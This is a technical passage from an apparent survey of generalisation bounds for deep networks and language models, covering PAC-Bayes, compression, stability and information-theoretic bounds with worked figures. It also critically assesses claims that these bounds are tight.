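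In the PAC-Bayes versions, the dependence term is a distance between the distribution of paths and a prior over paths. In others, it measures the information that the path carries about the data. Leroux and colleagues call these terms "essentially intractable" for stochastic gradient descent and for Adam, another common optimiser. Without a value for the dependence term, nobody can calculate the bound or tell whether it is tight.

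Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025), in *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, replace the dependence term with a stability parameter β, which limits how much replacing one training example can change the losses along the path. Their framework recovers the classical stability bounds at one extreme and worst-case bounds over a fixed class at the other. According to *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026), recent bounds based on the shape of the path rely either on this framework or on PAC-Bayes theory for random sets.

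Removing the intractable term makes the bounds looser. The new bounds limit the average gap over datasets instead of holding with high probability for one dataset, and they scale with the cube root of β. Even if β were as small as 1/n, with n = 50,000 examples and a loss between 0 and 1, the version based on connecting lines would be about 0.11 before adding anything for the complexity of the path, whereas a held-out set of 10,000 examples gives a margin of about 0.012.

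The survey's abstract calls the guarantees in this line of work non-vacuous, but the survey's comparison of a dozen bounds lists their terms and assumptions without computed values. Two researchers who developed several of these bounds supervised the survey, so it is not an independent assessment. The theorems assume that the path is stable, which is itself a claim about how networks train.

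## Bounds computed on trained networks and language models

A bound is useful for a particular network only if someone can compute its complexity term for that network. The description-length bound meets this condition, but it is low only if the network can be stored in a very small file. PAC-Bayes bounds relax that requirement because they require only an approximate description of the weights. Most of the non-vacuous bounds that researchers have computed for deep networks use PAC-Bayes, compression, or both.

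### A distribution over networks

A PAC-Bayes bound concerns a probability distribution Q over parameter settings instead of a single setting. To classify an image, one draws a network from Q and takes its answer. The error of Q is the average error of the networks drawn from it. One must also fix a prior P over the same settings in advance. The complexity term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of Q from P:

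KL(Q‖P) = average over h drawn from Q of ln( Q(h) / P(h) )

It is zero when Q and P are the same, and it grows as Q concentrates on settings to which P gives little weight. For continuous parameters, Q(h) and P(h) are densities. With probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution Q satisfies

test(Q) ≤ train(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) )

If Q puts all its weight on one network h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)) and the formula is almost the Occam's razor bound. Spreading Q out makes the divergence smaller. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* explains this reduction in terms of codes. Describing one exact network takes many bits, but if any network drawn from Q would do, the choice among them can encode a second message, whose length is subtracted from the total. A network whose weights can all shift a little without changing its answers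 therefore needs only a rough description.

Because the inequality holds for every Q at once, one may pick Q after seeing the data, and may even search for the Q that gives the lowest bound. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, did exactly that. They turned MNIST into a two-class problem, with the digits 0 to 4 against 5 to 9, and trained fully connected networks on 55,000 images by stochastic gradient descent until almost no training errors remained. They then added Gaussian noise to each weight wᵢ, with its own variance sᵢ. Their prior was also Gaussian, with one variance λ for all weights, and they centred it on the random weights wᵢ⁰ from which training had started. This is legitimate because the starting point does not depend on the data. For these choices the divergence is

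KL = ½ Σ [ (wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)²/λ + sᵢ/λ − 1 − ln(sᵢ/λ) ]

The first term penalises the distance each weight has moved. The remaining terms cancel when sᵢ equals λ and otherwise penalise noise that is narrower or wider than the prior's. Wide noise usually lowers the total penalty but causes training errors, so the best Q balances the two.

Dziugaite and Roy found it by starting from the trained weights and running 200,000 further steps of gradient descent on the bound itself, adjusting the weights, the noise and λ together. Because they had tuned λ on the data, they then rounded it to a value on a grid fixed in advance and used a union bound to account for the choice. They estimated the training error of Q from 150,000 random draws and added a small allowance for sampling error.

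For a network with 600 hidden units and 471,000 parameters, the divergence came to 5,144 and the noisy network's training error to 2.8%. The square-root formula turns these numbers into a bound of about 24.5%. Dziugaite and Roy used a sharper version, which replaces the plain difference between the two error rates with their own divergence. Writing q for the training error and p for the test error, it is

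q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1)

The highest p that satisfies this is 16.1%. Across six networks with up to 2.4 million parameters, the bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%. The noisy networks got 3.2% to 3.5% of the test images wrong, and the original networks 1.3% to 1.8%. Guessing would be wrong about half the time, so the bounds guarantee better accuracy than guessing, but they are at best about five times the noisy networks' test error.

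A divergence of 5,144 corresponds to about 7,400 bits, so the useful content of the 471,000 weights fits in less than a kilobyte. When Dziugaite and Roy trained the same network on random labels, the divergence was 201,131 and the bound was vacuous, even though the search had let the training error rise to 11%.

The guarantee covers the noisy network, not the one that training produced. On true labels, the original weights stayed close to the centre of the noise distribution, which Dziugaite and Roy take as a sign that stochastic gradient descent had ended in a wide region of low error. Their working hypothesis is that stochastic gradient descent finds good solutions only when such a region surrounds them. They did not compare these solutions with other networks that fit the same images, so the experiment shows that the regions are wide but not that training is more likely to reach wide ones.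 They leave the question of whether training must end in such a region to future work.

### Codes in place of noise

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) instead built the prior from a compression scheme, as in the description-length bound. They then subtracted the bits saved by adding a little noise to the remaining weights.

They first applied the method to LeNet-5, an early network for reading digits, with 431,000 parameters. They kept only 1.5% of its weights, rounded those to 16 distinct values and stored their positions compactly. The file took up 8.1 kilobytes, the noise reduced its effective size by 1.9 kilobytes, and the bound on test error for MNIST was 46%. On ImageNet they used MobileNet, a compact design for phones, and compressed it to an effective size of 350 kilobytes. The compressed network classified 65% of the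 training images correctly, and the bound on its test error was 96.5%. After pruning, but before rounding and noise, the network's measured error was 40%.

With 1,000 classes, random guessing is wrong 99.9% of the time, so the 96.5% bound is non-vacuous, but only narrowly. It also depends on the sharper formula, because the square-root version gives more than 120% for the same file size and training error. Zhou and colleagues call their bounds "far from tight". They calculate that if a network with 10% training error and 30% test error fitted into 30 kilobytes, the bound would be about a third.

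They also proved a partial converse. If a training procedure overfits, its output can be used to tell which examples it has seen, so the output must contain a good deal of information about the training set and cannot compress well on average. In their experiments, overfitted networks were harder to compress only when the compression was heavy. Removing half the weights from 56-layer networks barely lowered training accuracy, even when the networks had memorised completely random labels. When more weights were removed, accuracy fell faster the more labels were random.

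Sanae Lotfi, Marc Finzi, Andrew Gordon Wilson and three others compressed much further in the 2022 paper by changing how the network trains. They wrote its D weights as

θ = θ⁰ + J w

where θ⁰ is the random starting point, J is a fixed random matrix and w is a list of only d numbers, with d far smaller than D. Gradient descent adjusts w alone. The team then rounded w to a few learned values and gave common values shorter codes. They tried different values of d and kept the one with the lowest bound, adding a few bits to the description for the choice.

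The best MNIST network took up 0.38 kilobytes, and its bound was 11.6%. The bound was 58.2% for CIFAR-10, 94.6% for CIFAR-100 and 93.5% for ImageNet. On ImageNet, the compressed file was about an eighth the size of Zhou and colleagues', but the bound was only three points lower because such a small network fits the data badly. The bound's formula implies that the compressed network misclassifies roughly 70% of its training images.

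The team also used the bounds to compare tasks and architectures. On CIFAR-10, the bound was lower for a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, than for a fully connected network with the same 500,000 parameters. After the researchers shuffled the pixels, which destroys the local patterns that filters detect, the convolutional network lost this advantage and was less compressible than the fully connected one. With shuffled labels, every bound was 100%. Test error changes in the same way, so the bounds reflect structure in the data even where they are loose.

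The same paper tests the optimiser by computing each step from all the examples instead of a small random batch. This changed the best MNIST bound from 11.55% to 11.20% and the CIFAR-10 bound for one architecture from 74.7% to 75.3%. The team concludes that the implicit biases of stochastic gradient descent are "not at all necessary" for understanding why networks generalise. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because it removes the randomness of the batches but keeps gradient descent, its starting point and the low-dimensional subspace. Two nearly equal upper bounds also do not show that the true errors are equal.

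### Priors trained on part of the data

A prior may depend on data that is not used to evaluate the bound. One can therefore train a network on part of the training set, centre the prior on that network and evaluate the bound on the rest. In 2021, María Pérez-Ortiz and others combined such a data-dependent prior with direct optimisation of the bound. According to the 2022 paper, this lowered their bounds from 21.7% to 1.5% on MNIST and from 90.0% to 16.7% on CIFAR-10. The 2022 paper's own bounds also fell with data-dependent priors, from 58.2% to 16.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 93.5% to 40.9% on ImageNet.

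These are valid guarantees. The objection, which the 2022 team makes against its own best numbers, is that the improvement comes from turning part of the training set into a held-out set. The bound charges only for the step from the prior to the final network, and the search for the lowest bound makes this step as small as possible. If the final network is simply the one trained on the first part, what remains is

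test error ≤ error on the second part + √( (ln(Dm/δ) + 2) / (2m − 1) )

where m is the number of examples in the second part. Apart from minor terms, this is the limit from a held-out set. The team found that applying a plain held-out bound to the prior network gave values as good as earlier data-dependent bounds, or better. Whatever the network learned from the first part, the bound leaves unexplained.

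Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) found the same effect in *Bound to Disagree*. They trained a network on half of their CIFAR-10 training images, then trained a small add-on on the other half while searching for the best compression bound. The add-on that gave the best bound was only 0.03 kilobytes, about 240 bits, and improved the network marginally if at all. In their PAC-Bayes version, the divergence was only 1.6.

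Starting from a network trained on a different task has a similar effect. Pretraining on ImageNet lowered the 2022 team's bound for CIFAR-10 from 58.2% to 35.1%. This bound covers the fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 but takes the pretraining as given.

### Language models

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Its usual loss, in bits per token, is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually followed. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) extended compression bounds to this setting, which meant handling a loss with no upper limit, far larger models and data points that depend on each other.

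The loss is unlimited because a model that gives the true next token a probability near zero incurs an enormous penalty. Lotfi and colleagues therefore mix the model's prediction with a uniform one over the V tokens of the vocabulary:

p = (1 − α) · p(model) + α / V

The loss then lies within a range of width Δ = log₂(1 + (1 − α)V/α), and Δ multiplies the square-root term of the bound. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and α = 0.1, the range is about 18.8 bits and the mixing adds at most 0.15 bits to the loss. A smaller α adds less to the loss but widens the range, and one can tune α after training.

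To compress the models, Lotfi and colleagues combined the random subspace with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which writes the change to a large weight matrix as the product of two thin ones. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million entries, but a rank-4 change to it takes only 8,000 numbers, and the subspace reduces these further. LoRA alone gave vacuous bounds on the share of wrongly predicted tokens, and the subspace alone fitted the text badly. The combination, SubLoRA, gave non-vacuous bounds on both this error rate and the loss for models with more than 800 million parameters. A bound is non-vacuous here if it is better than a uniform guess, which for a vocabulary of 50,000 has a loss of 15.6 bits per token and an error rate of 99.998%.

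The derivation assumes that data points are independent. Copying each document in a training set 1,000 times would multiply n by 1,000 without adding information, and the formula would give a much smaller but meaningless bound. Tokens within a document are also dependent, though less strongly, because the topic and the words already used make some continuations much more likely than others. Lotfi and colleagues therefore count each document as one data point and use its loss per token as a single observation.

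They also consider cutting the whole collection into sequences of equal length and drawing from these at random. The draws are then independent however similar the sequences are, but the guarantee applies only to the average loss over that fixed collection and no longer covers newly written text.

Setting n to the number of documents rather than the number of tokens makes the bound much looser. OpenWebText, the collection of web pages that Lotfi and colleagues used, has more than 9 billion tokens. Suppose these made up 9 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. For a model with a billion 16-bit parameters and the range of 18.8 bits, the square-root term would be about 470 bits per token, far above the threshold of 15.6. With n equal to the number of tokens, it would be just under 15. Storing each parameter in 4 bits would halve that to 7.4, so the bound could stay below the threshold after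 adding a realistic training loss.

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) counts tokens instead of documents as data points. Azuma's inequality, a standard result, shows how to do this even though the tokens depend on one another. For a fixed model, the loss on each actual token is compared with the expected loss given the preceding text. The difference averages zero whatever came before, which is enough for the sum of the differences to obey the same kind of limit as a sum of independent coin tosses. Here too the guarantee becomes narrower, because it concerns the expected loss if each next token were redrawn after the text that actually preceded it, not the loss on new documents.

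Wilson cites this work for non-vacuous bounds on models with billions of parameters, and a 2025 paper by Finzi and others for bounds that allow for dependence between tokens. The 2025 paper's title, *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, is consistent with Lotfi and colleagues' finding that larger language models compress better and get lower bounds. In the 2022 image experiments, by contrast, networks with fewer parameters got lower bounds.

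Lotfi and colleagues think their result disproves the claim that larger models are merely better at regurgitating their training data. This is fair as a statement about averages, because a model that only recited its training set could not have a low loss on new documents. But a model with a low average loss could still reproduce some passages word for word. The models they measured were also trained entirely through SubLoRA, which keeps them compressible by design, whereas companies ordinarily train models without this restriction.

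### Bounds for the network as trained

All the figures so far belong to altered networks, with noisy or rounded weights or with training confined to a subspace. *Bound to Disagree* gives a way to cover the original. If a network f gets an input wrong, then a second network h either gets it wrong too or disagrees with f, so

test(f) ≤ test(h) + probability that f and h disagree

One picks a surrogate, an h that has a good bound of its own, and estimates the disagreement on extra inputs, which can be unlabelled.

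For an 18-layer network with a measured error of 5.8% on CIFAR-10, the best bound that Bazinet and colleagues obtained was 17.4%. This bound relied on a held-out set, because its surrogate was a network trained on a random subset of the examples and tested on the others. Another surrogate depended on a small, chosen subset of the training examples, with a union bound to account for the choice. It used neither pretraining nor a held-out set, and the bound rose to 57.1%, close to the 58.2% from compression. A compressed surrogate with half its training done in advance gave 35.1%. That surrogate's own bound was 20.2%, although it made more than twice as many errors as the original network. The original network's bound was higher because it added the disagreement between the two networks to the surrogate's bound.

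Bazinet and colleagues also computed two older kinds of bound for the unaltered network. A norm-based bound was about 3 × 10⁸% on MNIST and 4 × 10²¹% on CIFAR-10. A bound that Khoat Than and Dat Phan published in 2025, which divides the input space into regions, was 86.6% on MNIST and 90.6% on CIFAR-10. Their paper's title calls the bound non-vacuous, and both values are below 100%, but the CIFAR-10 value is above the 90% error rate of random guessing among its ten classes.

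The bounds were mixed for two pretrained language models fine-tuned to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The maximum possible loss was 0.18. For DistilBERT, the bound was 0.059 and the measured loss was 0.012. For GPT-2, which is about twice the size, the bound was 0.152 and the measured loss was 0.010. The surrogates kept the pretrained weights, so these bounds take the pretraining as given.

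In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate a bound without using the network's weights. They divide the training set into five parts and train an extra network on each combination of four. They then classify each image in the part left out by majority vote among its nearest training images, measuring distance in the network's last hidden layer. The bound is the sum of three quantities, each with a margin for chance: the error of this nearest-neighbour vote, how often the vote disagrees with the extra network, and how often the extra network disagrees with the one trained on all the data. They measure the last quantity on the standard test images, without using the labels.

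With a 50-layer network, the bound was 12.4% on CIFAR-10, where the measured error was 4.3%, and 44.6% on CIFAR-100, where the measured error was 19.4%. Göring and colleagues place their proof in the tradition of held-out testing, and the bounds are low because of that testing. The nearest-neighbour vote does not make the bound tighter, because one could measure the extra network's own error on the held-out data, and that error can never exceed the first two quantities combined.

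The vote is useful for diagnosis because it shows whether images of the same class lie close together inside the network. Göring and colleagues added a penalty that pushes such images apart and trained networks on photographs of house numbers. Training accuracy stayed near 100%, while test accuracy fell towards 10%, the level expected from guessing. They take this as evidence that the arrangement of classes causes generalisation. This evidence is weakened because the nearest-neighbour error is measured on unseen images, so it partly measures the generalisation it is supposed to explain. But the experiment does show that gradient descent on a slightly different objective finds networks that fit the training data and fail on unseen images.

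Their lowest ImageNet figure, 23.1%, is for a different model, a nearest-neighbour classifier on top of DINOv2, which is a frozen pretrained image model. The guarantee comes from held-out labels and assumes that the pretraining was independent of the images used for the bound.

The table compares the main figures. A dash means the source lists the bound without a measured error next to it.

| Source | Model and data | Bound | Measured error | What the bound covers | Held-out or extra data |
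|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | 600 hidden units, two-class MNIST | 16.1% | 3.4% | Noisy copy | None |
| Zhou and colleagues | LeNet-5, MNIST | 46% | – | Compressed, noisy copy | None |
| Zhou and colleagues | MobileNet, ImageNet | 96.5% | 40%, before rounding and noise | Compressed, noisy copy | None |
| The 2022 paper | LeNet-5, MNIST | 11.6% | – | Network trained in a subspace, then rounded | None |
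| The 2022 paper | Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | – | Network trained in a subspace, then rounded | None |
| The 2022 paper | CIFAR-10, data-dependent prior | 16.6% | – | Compressed change to a trained network | Part of the training set |
| Bazinet and colleagues | 18-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 17.4% | 5.8% | Network as trained | Held-out labels and unlabelled images |
| Bazinet and colleagues | GPT-2, Amazon reviews | 0.152 (loss, maximum 0.18) | 0.010 (loss) | Network as trained | Pretraining and unlabelled reviews |
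| Göring and colleagues | 50-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 12.4% | 4.3% | Network as trained | Held-out labels and unlabelled images |
| Göring and colleagues | DINOv2 features, ImageNet | 23.1% | 20.9% | Nearest-neighbour classifier | Pretraining and held-out labels |

On CIFAR-10, every bound below 20% in the table relies on held-out labels. The best bounds that use neither held-out labels nor pretraining are between 57% and 59%, while ordinary networks have an error rate of about 5%.

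### Do these bounds already explain generalisation?

Wilson argues that they do, and that deep learning never required a new theory of generalisation. In his view, a model that can express any solution can still generalise, as long as it prefers simple solutions among those that fit the data. He calls this preference a soft inductive bias. His example is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty that increases with the order of the term. It finds a simple curve when the data come from one, but it also fits pure noise exactly, just as the networks of Zhang and colleagues fitted random labels. Wilson also points to Gaussian processes, a classical method that puts a prior directly on functions. They too can fit CIFAR-10 with partly random labels, and their accuracy on new images declines steadily as the share of random labels rises.

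These examples show that fitting noise is not unique to neural networks and is compatible with learning. Wilson is also right that PAC-Bayes and compression bounds differ between true and random labels, which is the test Zhang and colleagues set for any measure of generalisation. For example, Dziugaite and Roy report a divergence of 5,144 for true labels and 201,131 for random labels.

His evidence that the bounds are "surprisingly tight" is less convincing. He cites an error bound of 16.6% on CIFAR-10, which comes from a data-dependent prior. The 2022 paper, which he co-wrote, argues that such bounds do not explain the learning that went into the prior, and recommends data-independent bounds for understanding generalisation. The data-independent bound on CIFAR-10 is 58.2%. This proves that the network has learned something general, since guessing would be wrong 90% of the time, but the same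 bound would also hold for a network with ten times the error of a good one.

A larger difficulty is explaining where the preference for simple solutions comes from. In the polynomial example, Wilson wrote it into the objective. A network trained without a penalty has no such term, and the evaluator's prior cannot replace it. The bound certifies only that the trained network is compressible, and in the 2022 experiments, as in those with SubLoRA, the researchers ensured this by confining training to a small subspace. Their results show that gradient descent can find compressible networks with moderate error under this restriction, but not whether or why ordinary training, which can change all the weights, ends at such networks.

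Wilson argues that parameter settings that fit the data and generalise take up vastly more volume than those that fit but generalise poorly, so the optimiser needs no special preference for the good ones. He cites networks that generalise well after training without random batches, and others that researchers found by drawing parameters at random until one fitted the data. This would explain why training finds compressible networks, but the claim concerns the whole space of solutions, so a bound computed at one solution cannot confirm it. Dziugaite and Roy's noise distribution measures the width of the region around a single trained network, but not the volume of bad solutions elsewhere.

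## Bounds that follow the training algorithm

The bounds computed on trained networks hold for any optimiser, and several theorems show that no bound this general can be close to the true error in every case. Bounds that take the training procedure as an input might instead support claims about training itself.

### What the weights alone cannot reveal

The most general of these theorems comes from Gastpar and colleagues. It concerns a class of functions with VC dimension d and an estimator that sees the training set and the learned function but not the algorithm. The estimator succeeds if its output is within ε of the true error with high probability, for every algorithm and every data source that some function in the class fits perfectly. If the training set has at most d/2 examples, no estimator succeeds with an ε below about 1/8. A uniformly tight bound would provide such an estimator,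 so no such bound exists for training sets of this size.

To see why, take d points that the class shatters, label them at random and draw the training examples from them. Suppose one algorithm happens to favour the true labelling and returns it whenever it fits the data, which gives zero error. Another returns an arbitrary function that fits the training examples, so it mislabels about half of the points it has not seen. At least half of the d points are unseen, so its error is about 1/4 or more. Both algorithms can return the same function on the same examples. The estimator must then produce the same estimate for both, and the best single estimate is off by about 1/8.

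The argument works even for a small collection of ordinary photographs, Gastpar and colleagues point out, as long as nobody assumes any relation between the photographs and their labels. The theorem therefore does not show that a particular bound is loose for a particular network trained on real labels. It also does not rule out bounds that are tight for a stated set of data sources or algorithms, and Gastpar and colleagues want anyone who proposes a bound to specify that set. They acknowledge the view that uniform tightness is unimportant, because anyone can compute a bound on a trained model and see whether it is tight.

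Knowing the training algorithm helps to bound the error in some cases, such as when the algorithm ignores its data and always returns the same function. The training error is then an excellent estimate of the true error. For algorithms that learn, however, Gastpar and colleagues prove a trade-off between learning well and being able to certify success. Their example is parity functions, each of which takes some of an input's d binary digits and outputs 1 if the number of ones among them is odd. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learned parity function has an error of 0 if it is the correct one and 1/2 otherwise.

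With fewer than d examples, more than one parity function fits the data. Suppose the algorithm returns a function from a favoured subset whenever one fits. The true function may be that one, or a parity function outside the subset that gives the same answers on the training examples. Even someone with the algorithm's complete code cannot tell which. For some true functions, any estimate misses the true error by at least 1/4 with a probability of at least 14%. In the version with 11 labels, the estimate is hardly better than a coin toss, missing by about 0.45 with a probability above 40%.

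Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, require a bound to be tight only on average over a given family of data sources. Even then, no tight bound exists for algorithms that always choose from a favoured set of functions, if those functions have almost nothing in common and the training set is small. For a class of VC dimension d, their first theorem covers samples up to the order of √d, and they leave open what happens between √d and d. They also prove that a tight bound does exist whenever removing several training examples barely changes the algorithm's loss. Finally, they relate the existence of a tight bound to how much the true error still varies across the family once the training set is known, so it depends on both the algorithm and the data.

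*Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (Bartlett and Long, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion for linear regression, using the smallest-norm predictor that fits noisy labels exactly. Its theorem covers any bound that depends only on the learned predictor, the number of examples n and the confidence level. The bound must hold for every data source whose inputs and labels have tails no heavier than a standard Gaussian's, and it must not grow too quickly as n increases. For any such bound, there are data sources with Gaussian inputs on which the predictor's error is within a constant times 1/√n of the best possible, but the bound on that excess error stays above a fixed constant for most sample sizes.

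The proof compares two sources of data. In the first, inputs come from a continuous distribution, so no training input appears again and fitting the noise does little harm. In the second, all inputs come from a fixed list only a constant factor longer than the training set. New examples therefore often repeat a training input, and the predictor returns the noisy label it saw in training. On an input that appeared once in training, its expected squared error is twice the noise variance, while the best predictor's error equals the noise variance. The predictors learned from the two sources look alike, so a bound valid for the second source must be too large for the first.

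This does not contradict the exact norm-based bounds of Koehler and colleagues, because those bounds assume Gaussian data, which rules out the fixed list. As in the parity example, the bound becomes tight with an added assumption about the data that cannot be derived from the weights.

### Swapping one training example

Algorithmic stability is the oldest way to make a generalisation bound depend on the training algorithm. An algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if, for every training set and every test example, replacing one training example changes the trained model's average loss on the test example by at most ε. Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff introduced this definition in 2002.

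A stable algorithm has a small expected gap between training and test loss. Suppose z is one of the n training examples and z′ is a fresh example from the same source. The average loss on z after training with z equals the average loss on z′ after training with z′ in its place. By stability, swapping z for z′ in the training set changes the loss on z′ by at most ε, so this average is within ε of the average loss on z′ after training on the original set, which is the expected test loss. The same holds for every training example, so the expected gap is at most ε.

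A guarantee for a single training run is harder to prove. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrak, 2018) improves the older limit on the gap from the order of (ε + 1/n)·√(n ln(1/δ)) to the order of √((ε + 1/n) ln(1/δ)). For ε = 0.001, n = 50,000 and a 95% guarantee, with the constants set to 1, the limit falls from about 0.40 to about 0.055. Later proofs lowered the limit to the order of ε + 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors. Liu and Lu (2020) proved in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* that stability alone cannot give a better rate, which is what "tight" means in the title.

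### How far two training runs drift apart

*Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) finds ε for stochastic gradient descent by comparing two runs that start from the same weights but use training sets that differ in one example. Each step uses one example, taken from the same position in both training sets. Let D be the distance between the two runs' weights. The loss has a slope of at most L, so its values at the two sets of weights differ by at most L·D. It is also β-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved.

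With probability 1 − 1/n, both runs use the same example. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) and the step size α is at most 2/β, such a step never increases D. With probability 1/n, the step uses the example in which the sets differ. Each run then moves by at most αL, so D grows by at most 2αL. Adding up the expected growth over T steps and multiplying by L gives

ε ≤ (2L²/n) · (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T)

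The bound depends on the training procedure only through the sum of its step sizes. With a constant step size α, each pass through the data adds 2L²α to the bound, whatever the size of the training set, because a larger set also takes more steps. For L = 1 and α = 0.01, ten passes give a bound of 0.2. Collecting more data lowers the bound only if the number of passes or the step size also falls.

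For a strongly convex loss, which curves upwards by at least γ in every direction, a shared step brings the two runs closer together. Hardt and colleagues therefore obtain a bound of 2L²/(γn), which does not grow with the number of steps.

The loss of a neural network is not convex, so a shared step can push the two runs apart. For example, if they are on opposite sides of a ridge, each moves down its own side. One step can multiply D by up to 1 + αβ. For α = 0.01 and β = 10, this factor is 1.1, so 100 steps can multiply D by almost 14,000. At a constant step size, the limit therefore grows exponentially with training time.

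Hardt and colleagues avoid this by letting the step size fall at least as fast as c/t, where t is the number of the step and c is a constant. The growth factors from step t₀ to step T then multiply to at most about (T/t₀)^(βc), which is a power of T. They also use the fact that the runs are identical until they first meet the differing example. The probability that this happens within the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n. For a loss between 0 and 1, the two parts of the argument give

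ε ≤ t₀/n + (2L² / (β(n − 1))) · (T/t₀)^(βc)

and the best choice of t₀ makes this roughly T^(βc/(βc + 1)) / n.

With n = 50,000, L = 1, β = 10, c = 0.1 and ten passes, their full formula gives a limit of about 0.013, close to what a held-out set of 10,000 examples provides. But the step size falls to two millionths by the end of the first pass. The step sizes over all 500,000 steps add up to 1.37, a total that a run with a constant step size of 0.01 would reach in 137 steps. With c = 1, the formula gives 3.6, which is vacuous.

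The same analysis accounts for some common techniques. Weight decay at rate μ replaces β with β − μ in the growth factor. Dropout and limits on the size of gradients reduce the effective L. Each technique lowers the bound, but this does not prove that it reduces the true gap.

Hardt and colleagues conclude that if stochastic gradient descent fits the data in a reasonable number of steps, the result generalises. It remains to explain why networks fit real data so quickly. Speed alone does not separate learning from memorising on CIFAR-10, where Zhang and colleagues' networks took only a small constant factor longer to fit random labels than true ones. Uniform stability must also hold for any labels. Because the small Inception network had a gap of about 90 points on random labels, every valid uniform-stability bound for a run of that length must be about 0.9 or more, even when the labels are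 true.

### Stability that depends on the data

More recent stability bounds let the data in. Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar (2025), in *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods*, study deep networks with smooth units, trained on all the examples at each step. For small enough steps, they prove that

expected gap ≤ (2.2/n) · (sum of the training losses at every step so far)

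Training loss falls faster on real labels than on random labels, so the sum and the bound are both smaller for real labels. The bound also depends on the whole course of training rather than only the endpoint, though it uses just one number per step.

The proof relies on the weights staying close to their starting values. It requires that some weights within a distance ρ of the starting point fit the training data, and that the network's width be at least a constant times (6ρ)^(6K + 4), where K is the number of hidden layers. With two hidden layers and ρ = 1, the width must be at least 6^16, or about 2.8 trillion, times the constant. Even if the constant were as low as 4, a network of width 500 would satisfy the condition only for ρ below about 0.23.

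Taheri and colleagues plotted the formula for networks with two hidden layers, between 250 and 600 units wide, trained on 2,000 to 12,000 images from two-class versions of MNIST and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing). The computed curves for the gap and the test loss stayed close to the measured ones at two step sizes and several widths. Most bounds are much less accurate, but they warn against treating the curves as verified bounds, because they could not check the width condition and used only one training set, while the theorem is about an average over many. The experiment supports the formula as a description of how the gap behaves on two easy tasks.

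Another theorem in the same paper weakens the case that networks learn well because their weights stay close to where they started. Each input has d coordinates, all +1 or −1, and the label is the product of two of them. Existing guarantees for training that stays near its starting point require about d² examples. Taheri and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer, trained with a step size equal to its width, needs only about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, and reaches almost perfect accuracy in about log d steps. Large steps therefore reduce the data needed for this task, even though they make the stability bound useless.

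*Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) changes the optimiser to a common variant in which each step carries over part of the previous one. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) changes the object under study, treating training as a path through functions instead of weights. This matters because two runs can end at distant weights that give the same predictions, and an argument based on the distance D would count them as unstable.

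A stability bound describes training paths in only one respect, by limiting how far changing a single example can move the result. It gives no information about which function training reaches. An algorithm that never moves from its starting point is perfectly stable but learns nothing, and two equally stable algorithms can prefer entirely different functions. A large upper limit on D also doesn't show that real runs move far apart, because the derivation assumes the worst possible growth at every step.

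### How much the weights reveal about the data

Information-theoretic bounds ask a related question about the whole training set at once. The mutual information I(S; W) measures how much knowing the trained weights W reduces uncertainty about the training set S. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, prove for a loss between 0 and 1 that

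expected gap ≤ √( I(S; W) / (2n) )

If training can return only |H| different functions, the mutual information is at most ln|H|, and the formula reproduces the main term of the finite-class bound. Mutual information is also the average KL divergence in a PAC-Bayes bound whose prior is the distribution of trained weights, averaged over possible training sets. Unlike uniform stability, mutual information depends on the data distribution, so it can differ between true and random labels.

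Noise makes the information finite and limits it step by step. Ankit Pensia, Varun Jog and Po-Ling Loh used this in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms* (2018). Suppose each of the d weights receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s after every gradient step. A step of length at most αL can then add no more than

(d/2) · ln( 1 + α²L² / (d s²) )

to the information, and one adds these amounts over the whole run. The total depends on step sizes and training time, as in the stability bound, but also on the noise.

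Keeping this total small takes a lot of noise. For a network with a million weights and 50,000 examples, if the noise vector is as long as the gradient step, a single step can add about 347,000 units of information, which already puts the bound at 1.9. To keep the bound at 0.1 after 1,000 steps, each step may add only one unit. The noise vector must then be about 700 times as long as the largest gradient step, which is very unlike ordinary training.

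Without noise, the information is often infinite. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020) explain in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* that a single real number drawn from a continuous distribution carries infinite information. Even finding a threshold on a line, a problem with a VC dimension of 1, can force a learner that fits its data to reveal an unlimited amount of information about that data.

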